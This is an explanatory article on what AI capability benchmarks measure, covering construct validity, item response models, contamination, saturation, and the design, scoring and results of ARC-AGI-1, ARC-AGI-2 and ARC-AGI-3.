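# What AI capability benchmarks measure, and whether one score can summarise general intelligence

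## What a benchmark score is, and what it takes for it to measure an ability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and follow progress over time, and buyers, regulators and journalists read the scores as evidence of what a system can do. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Their benchmarks include graduate-level exam questions, puzzles with an unfamiliar rule, and contests in which people pick the better of two replies. Researchers disagree about how far any of these scores measures a general ability such as reasoning, and about whether a single number could represent intelligence as a whole.

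### From answers to a number

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems from 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer the problems in a few words or figures. The metric is exact match, in which a program compares each final answer with an answer key and awards one point or none. A model with 870 matches on 1,000 such problems scores 87%. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Others give partial credit, or use human raters or a second language model as judge.

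That 87% describes accuracy on 1,000 particular questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, offers methods for drawing conclusions beyond the questions tested. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the report separates accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. People usually want to know the second, which has to be estimated and so has a margin of error. For a share p of right answers on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 100 questions, this is four percentage points, so the score could easily be that much higher or lower on a fresh set of 100 similar questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points.

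Even a perfectly precise score on a mathematics test would not be the same thing as mathematical ability. GSM8K consists of word problems, so a model needs reading comprehension as well as arithmetic, and a model with a calculator has an advantage over one without. Bean and colleagues also mention the AIME, a competition exam taken without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success there tells us little about how a model handles awkward numbers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds mistakes in answer keys, and studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. Changing a name leaves the mathematics the same, so a score that changes with it must depend partly on something else.

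Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics at all, because that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. But "mathematical ability" needs to be defined first. Branford and Kraft (2026) note in *The Benchmark Trap* that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model is in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. Both would call this "mathematical ability", but a test that suits the engineer may be useless to the scientist.

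### Constructs and validity

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Examples include proneness to anxiety and mathematical ability, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct testers say it measures.

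No single comparison settles whether a test measures an ability, because there is often no perfect measure to compare it with. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to place some trust in the mercury column because it rose when things felt hotter. They then found it more regular than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually worked out a theory that explained why mercury expands. By then, if hand and thermometer disagreed, people had reason to doubt the hand. Researchers have to justify trust in a test of an ability in a similar way, from many relations between its scores and other things.

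Much of this evidence consists of correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A rank correlation uses only the order of the test-takers. It is 1 when two tests put them in the same order, near 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores, it suits comparing benchmarks on which a percentage point means different things.

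The first of the usual checks is convergent validity, which means that tests of the same thing should agree. If a multiple-choice algebra test and a written one both measure skill in algebra, the same students should do well on both. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) wanted the two methods to be as different as possible, because agreement between nearly identical tests shows only that a test gives consistent results.

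Discriminant validity requires tests of different things to correlate less than tests of the same thing. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a test that fails this requirement is a "social intelligence" test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with a part of an ordinary mental alertness test that used a similar kind of task. The scores therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. A shared method can also produce a correlation by itself. In one early set of ratings, teachers' rated intelligence correlated at 0.63 with the rated quality of their voices, presumably because raters who thought well of a teacher rated that teacher higher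 on everything.

Language models make the discriminant check harder to pass. Kearns found that model size predicts performance so strongly, and on so many tests, that statistical estimates of a model's underlying abilities tend to become estimates of its size. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models almost identically even when they measure different things.

The remaining check is predictive validity, or whether a score predicts something outside the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test of how well a worker manipulates blocks may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer doesn't care about manipulating blocks. For a coding benchmark, the outcome to predict might be how often engineers can use a model's code without fixing it.

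### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A plain percentage depends on how hard the questions were, so percentages from different tests are not comparable. Item response models deal with this by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, which has one parameter for each question, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

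Only the gap between the two numbers matters. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and each further point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. For two imaginary models and three levels of difficulty the formula gives:

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Model B (ability 3) | 98% | 88% | 50% |

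If A takes a test of only the easiest questions and B takes one of only the hardest, A scores about 88% and B about 50%, even though B is stronger at every level. Analysts could correct for this if they knew the difficulties beforehand, but they don't, so they estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. This works across separate tests only if some models have taken both or the tests share some questions. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

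*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this formula to language models instead of students, alongside two richer versions. One adds a discrimination value for each question, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The other adds both this value and a floor for lucky guesses, around 25% on a four-option question. The simplest version assumes that all questions discriminate equally, which can be wrong. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them; within each benchmark, the most discriminating questions had values roughly ten times those of the least discriminating. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the version with discrimination values, reports an estimated ability instead of a percentage, and selects questions to suit the model being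 tested.

All these versions assume that a single ability underlies the answers. That is plausible for a set of algebra problems, but for a mixture of algebra, law and poetry it needs separate evidence, because it means assuming a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of what very different tests share.

### Reasoning, recall and contamination

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in 1943 that intelligence has two sides. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve new problems with little help from prior learning, and crystallised ability is the use of learned knowledge and procedures. Finding the next figure in a series mostly requires fluid ability, while vocabulary tests mostly measure crystallised ability.

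Many questions can be answered either by applying a learned method or by reasoning without one. Cattell's former student John Horn gave the example of working out how many shoes are worn by 100 hospital patients. Some have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others are barefoot, and the rest wear two shoes. Someone who has learned algebra can write x for the number of one-legged patients and find that the x cancels out. A child who hasn't learned algebra might notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, the same as the one-legged patients. Both get 100, so their answers don't show which method they used.

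A language model can also answer a question correctly because the question, or a close copy of it, was in its training data. This is called contamination, and it turns a problem that looks like a test of fluid ability into a test of memory. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues point to significant drops in performance on newly written questions of the same kind, which they take as a likely sign of contamination. Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers collect training text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate. A popular benchmark can also become a worse measure over time, as researchers keep whatever techniques raise its score until their methods fit the benchmark better than they fit the ability.

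Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's problems. Branford and Kraft describe the case of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI funded the work, and the two organisations kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a striking result on the benchmark. Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Readers of the score had to take the company's word that it had not done so, although this does not prove contamination.

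It is hard to detect any of this from average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the scores of 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, with those of 72 models from after June 2024 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer models scored markedly higher, even though their test was harder. They may well have been more able, but researchers need the models' answers to individual questions to distinguish greater ability from contamination.

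### How well existing benchmarks hold up

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers attend to validity. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

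Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, though 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Evidence for construct validity appeared in 53.4%, a generous count that includes mere suggestions that a design captured users' intentions better. Fewer articles compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena (35.2%), a natural first step in a convergent check, or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of the articles a reader cannot tell whether the leading model's advantage exceeds chance.

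These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which include some of the most prominent benchmarks.

A valid benchmark can stop being useful when it saturates, meaning that leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks, mainly from developers' own reports and highly cited papers. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, then converted the result into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the top models are indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation (0.7 or above), including 14 at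 0.9 or above.

The figure of "nearly half" depends on a technical choice, though the order of the benchmarks depends on it much less. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a benchmark of 400 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, their method gives a saturation index of 0.86, which is high, while the usual formula gives 0.05, which is low. When they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

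The same study found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones, but only four were private, which is too few to show that secrecy does not help. Older benchmarks were somewhat more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but this difference could be due to chance. If a test was valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, so it is not always a defect. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation weakens inferences from small score differences but does not prove a benchmark invalid.

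For any benchmark, or any index built from several, it helps to ask what the test-taker must do, what else could raise the score, and what the score predicts. In GSM8K, the test-taker must solve short word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Using a calculator or having trained on the problems could also raise the score. As for what the score predicts, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

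## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: finding a rule from a few examples

A high score on GSM8K may come from good reasoning or from training on similar problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to try to rule out the second explanation. It is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own unfamiliar rule. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, maintains both sets and runs contests with prize money.

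### Intelligence as efficiency

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the same capacity to learn would serve for many other skills. A chess program's skill doesn't imply that capacity, because its programmers may have written the knowledge in or trained it on more games than a person could play in many lifetimes. Chollet (2019) concludes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can make a system reach any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at a known task is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle one that its developers had not prepared it for.

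Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. The difficulty of generalising is the extent to which a solution goes beyond what the training examples already supply. Without the weights and averages of the full formula, each task contributes

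generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose two systems both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90. Knowledge and experience add up to 20 units for the first system and 100 for the second, so the first counts as five times as intelligent on those tasks.

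No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate this value for a real system. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, also questions the definition. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

ARC is Chollet's practical substitute for the formula, and he argues that it can measure a human-like form of fluid intelligence. But an ARC score is the share of tasks solved and is not divided by priors or experience, so it reflects efficiency only if the task design keeps both small.

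### How a task works

In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each task has two or more example pairs, usually about three, of an input grid and an output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new input. They have two attempts, and an answer is correct only if every cell is correct.

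The tasks require no language, and no knowledge of the world beyond what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire before about the age of four: objects hold together, things can be inside or outside other things, and small numbers can be counted and compared. Every task has a different rule, and the tasks used for official scores are not public.

Here is an invented task, much smaller than most real ones. Digits stand for colours, with 0 as the black background. Language models usually receive the grids in this format too.

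```
             input         output
Example 1    0 3 3 0 0     0 3 3 0 0
             0 3 3 0 0     0 3 3 0 0
             0 0 0 0 1     0 0 0 0 0

Example 2    4 4 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0 6     0 0 0 0 6
             0 6 6 6 6     0 6 6 6 6

Test         8 0 0 2 2     ?
             8 0 0 2 2
             0 0 0 0 2
```

In the first example, a block of four cells stays and a single cell disappears. Many rules fit this, such as "remove single cells", "remove colour 1", "clear the bottom row" or "keep only squares". The second example rules out these four, because a pair of 4s disappears from the top row while an L-shaped object stays at the bottom. In both examples, the larger object stays and the smaller one disappears. The larger object in the test grid is made of five 2s, so the answer is the same grid with the 8s changed to 0.

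The rule "keep the colour with the highest number" also fits both examples, but it would wrongly keep the 8s in the test grid. A person looking at coloured squares is unlikely to think of this rule, but a language model could find it because it reads the colours as digits, which have an order.

### What people can do

Two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that they scored 97% and 98%, and that at least one of them solved each task. For ARC-AGI-2, more than 400 members of the public without special training took part. Between two and ten people tried each task, and the final set contains only tasks that at least two of them solved. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

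These results show that each task can be solved by some people, but not that a typical person would score 100%. A task qualifies for ARC-AGI-2 even if eight of the ten people who try it fail. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average human score of 64% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which are somewhat easier than the private ones.

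### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | – | private tasks |
| 2024 | Contest entry with test-time training | 53.5% | – | private tasks |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3, preview version | 75.7% | – | semi-private tasks, about $26 per task |
| December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | – | semi-private tasks, about $4,560 per task |
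| April 2025 | OpenAI o3, released version | 53% | 2.9% | semi-private tasks, medium effort |
| November 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% | private tasks, $0.20 per task |
| November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | ARC Prize's leaderboard |

"Semi-private" tasks are unpublished, but they pass through AI companies' servers whenever ARC Prize tests a commercial model, so they could leak.

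The 2020 winner was a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. The advance in 2024 came from test-time training, in which a neural network trains further on each new task's examples before it answers. ARC Prize (2024) reports a top score of 55.5% in that year's contest, up from 33% at the start.

OpenAI's o3 was the first general-purpose language model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 0% for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o, after four years of building larger models. Both versions of the o3 test cost more per task than the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people. ARC Prize began publishing the cost of each result as a rough guide to efficiency. This figure covers the computing used to answer the tasks but not the earlier training, so it doesn't measure what Chollet means by experience.

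The o3 that OpenAI released was a different model, with less computing available for each answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort. At high effort it often returned no answer, and ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard.

By late 2026 ARC-AGI-1 had saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same score, 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models from stronger ones. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2. But ARC-AGI-2 is also nearly saturated for the strongest models. With 120 tasks and scores around 95%, the standard error is about two points, so GPT-6.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon (95.8% against 94.2%) could easily be chance.

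### Practice on similar tasks

These scores are weaker evidence of fluid ability than they would otherwise be, because the models had probably seen ARC material in training. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those digits stand for in ARC. Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that its training data included a lot of ARC material. The model could have learned the colour code from the public tasks, so this does not show that the hidden tasks had leaked.

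*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can improve a model's score through practice without seeing any hidden task. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, most hidden tasks will closely resemble some that the model has practised on. Each rule may still be new in detail, but the model has much less to work out. In Chollet's formula, this practice is a large increase in experience, so the same score implies less intelligence.

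The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the leading models, whether by accident or on purpose, but admits that it cannot tell how much this has raised their scores. Its main evidence is the colour code and how easy the method is to carry out. The approach certainly works to some degree, since the winners of the 2025 contest combined synthetic puzzles with test-time training.

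Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium effort after replacing the ten digits in the grids with ten symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which leaves every rule unchanged. Over two runs on the public evaluation tasks, accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to about 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. Some of the drop may have another cause, because even outside ARC, models see far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation marks. The model also kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score, which would be surprising if it had only memorised grids.

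### Very small networks

In 2025 a few researchers did well on ARC with networks that can do almost nothing else. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model, which improves a draft answer over repeated passes. It has 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), less than 0.01% as many as the large language models it was compared with. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

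The network's training data includes the example pairs from the tasks it will be tested on. Like test-time training, this is not cheating, because every test-taker may study the examples and the answers stay hidden. But it means the network specialises in a fixed list of puzzles, each with its own identifier. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public version that scores 40% on ARC-AGI-1. When given the right grids with the wrong identifiers, the network scored zero. The paper also found that the 40% depends on a vote among answers to 1,000 copies of each puzzle, altered by rotations, reflections and colour swaps. A single attempt at each original puzzle gave 29.25%.

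ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, describes similar tests of an earlier network, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Its makers had trained it on 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize removed the other 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from learning those particular puzzles rather than from general puzzle-solving skill. CompressARC, an even smaller program with 76,000 parameters, starts from scratch on each puzzle and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

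These networks make it hard to read an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. They learn from very little data, so on Chollet's definition they are fairly efficient, at least at ARC puzzles, though their designers helped by building in the knowledge that a rotated or recoloured puzzle keeps its rule. But the definition also refers to a range of tasks, and ARC covers only one kind. A language model with 45% on ARC-AGI-1 can also write an essay or fix a program, and the Tiny Recursive Model cannot, so the score alone doesn't measure breadth.

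A small network can also gain skill from extra examples. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-million-parameter network on 1,600 new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it answered 17.6% of the test grids correctly. With 24, it answered 77.4%, more than any of the eight much larger language models they tested, which were given only three.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

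A model can also produce a correct grid from an unintended rule, such as "keep the highest number". To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give their rule along with each answer. They tested each model on 480 test grids from ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the ARC format built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the designers' intention, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. Agreement between the raters was substantial (0.70, where 1 is perfect).

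The solution to one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. That happened to fit the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In other cases, an unintended rule gave the right answer. When o3 was given the grids as digits and had access to programming tools, it got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than human participants, who got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people, or about 9% if the many human rules that were too unclear to classify are excluded.

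The comparison is not quite even, because people saw coloured pictures and the models saw digits. The researchers acknowledge that people might also notice number patterns if they had to work from digits. When the models received pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids, so the score now understated how often it had found the rule. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

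All three models are now old. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Besides taking the usual test, each model had to use the rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models passed the usual test on 63% to 89% of the tasks, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written tasks, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

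Some of this drop comes simply from requiring five successes. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five independent uses will pass all five only 59% of the time. To account for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had already passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it attempted each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% when it attempted a single use five times. The difference is real but small, so much of the drop seems to come from ordinary unreliability. The models also ran mostly at low effort. No people took the five-part test, so we don't know how far a person would fall short of 100%.

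Mondorf and colleagues found the same unreliability with ten test grids per puzzle. The best-performing model, the openly available Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the grids correctly. It got at least one grid right on 93% of puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had always either applied the right rule faultlessly or missed it completely, both figures would have been about 63%. It must often have found only part of the rule, or found the rule and made mistakes in applying it. Ordinary ARC tasks have only one or two test grids, which is too few to reveal this.

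### What the two tests detected

ARC Prize agrees that the tests have lost much of their value for today's models, but says they were informative earlier. From 2019 to 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. This steadily raised scores on many benchmarks, but ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed near zero until they jumped when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change, and that ARC-AGI-2 tracked the progress that followed in 2025.

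The preview version of o3 may have done well because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. The version released in April 2025 suggests that this training was not the whole explanation. OpenAI said that it had not trained that model directly on ARC, though some indirect exposure was likely, and it still scored ten times as high as GPT-4o. Models that answer without extended reasoning were also still doing poorly as of March 2026, despite all the ARC material in circulation by then. If recalling familiar puzzles were enough, they should have improved too.

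Readers could not have identified the change from the score alone, because specialised contest entries had reached the same 53% without a reasoning model. Comparing successive general-purpose models on the same test supports the claim that reasoning models can handle unfamiliar rules that earlier models could not, but it is a much weaker measure of how much fluid ability a model scoring 98.5% has. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to general intelligence, and pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. The foundation has since concluded that hidden tasks must differ in kind from the public ones to test generalisation.

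## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unknown game, and how the test set-up changes the score

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the coloured-grid puzzles of earlier versions with small video games. Those puzzles came with worked examples, and it was always clear what an answer should look like. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has no examples, instructions or stated goal, and must find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. Over the next eight months the best official score rose from 0.5% to 100%. Much of that rise came from better models, but some came from changes to the software through which the models played.

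### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the previous move. The available actions vary by game. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. A language model receives the grid as text. The prompt tells it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

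Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial so easy that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In the maze game tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through, deal with guards and anticipate moving patrols. The games have four-character labels because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games are meant to test. Exploration means acting to gather information. Modelling means using what one has seen to build a picture of the game that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out which situations to aim for. Planning and execution means finding a sequence of moves that leads there, and correcting it when something unexpected happens. The static puzzles required modelling but no exploration, because the examples supplied all the information. ARC Prize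 reports one score for all four abilities, so a low score doesn't show which ones a model lacked.

The designers tried to keep existing knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared programs that solve them. If one program could solve both games and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, the games probably had too much in common. The designers also required that a million random moves not complete any level beyond the tutorial.

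Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for the prize contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways. Practising on imitations of the public games should therefore help less than it did for ARC-AGI-2.

### How the score works

In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the best entry was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried those, hoping to hit on a winning combination. It scored 12.58%. ARC Prize regards this kind of trial and error as a poor sign of intelligence, so its scoring rule also counts how many actions a player needs. For each level that an AI completes, the rule compares its actions with a human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level:

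level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between them. A level that it doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels weigh more: the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 actions on each:

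| Level | Weight | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 4.75 |

The game score is 4.75/15, or about 32%. An AI that finished all five levels in 20 actions each would get 25%, less than the one that never reached the end. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a model that scores 25% hasn't necessarily solved a quarter of them.

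To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because by then the level is worth less than 4%. But a model stopped on an early level also misses the later ones, which carry most of the weight.

The published rules are inconsistent about how much extra credit an AI can earn by beating the human baseline. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%. The paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give a maximum of 115%. The change log in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* records that the maximum level score rose "from 100% to 115%" in April 2026, so the limit almost certainly applies after squaring. The two readings can give quite different results. If the AI in the invented game takes 8 actions on each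 of the first four levels and 15 on the fifth, it scores 91% with a 115% maximum, but 100%, the most any game can give, with a 132% maximum.

Extra credit also lets an AI score 100% without beating people on every level, although ARC Prize has described 100% as requiring that. If the AI took 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 11 on the last, it would still score 100%. Extra credit cannot make up for an unfinished level, because a separate limit caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that completes all but the last of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

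### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Participants had never seen the games and had one attempt at each. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

As with ARC-AGI-2, this is all ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All 10 people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

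The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. Because people who got stuck are excluded, the baseline on a hard level describes a typical successful player. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize changed it in April 2026 after finding at least one level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest count impossible to reach. Together with the higher maximum for each level, the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

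At launch, ARC Prize contrasted humans at 100% with AI systems at under 1%. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people could solve, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score. OpenAI estimated from the published recordings that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. momom2, a commenter on the discussion site GreaterWrong, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to get a striking result. The complaint is fair, but the gap was still very large. In a game with six levels, completing only the tutorial at human pace earns 1/21, or about 5%. A model that did this in one game out of ten and completed nothing in the others would score 0.5%. The models scored so low mainly because they failed to complete levels, and squaring their efficiency made little difference.

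### How the harness changed the scores

A harness is the software that controls a model's input, memory and tools during a test. For its official scores, ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, with one short prompt and no tools. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

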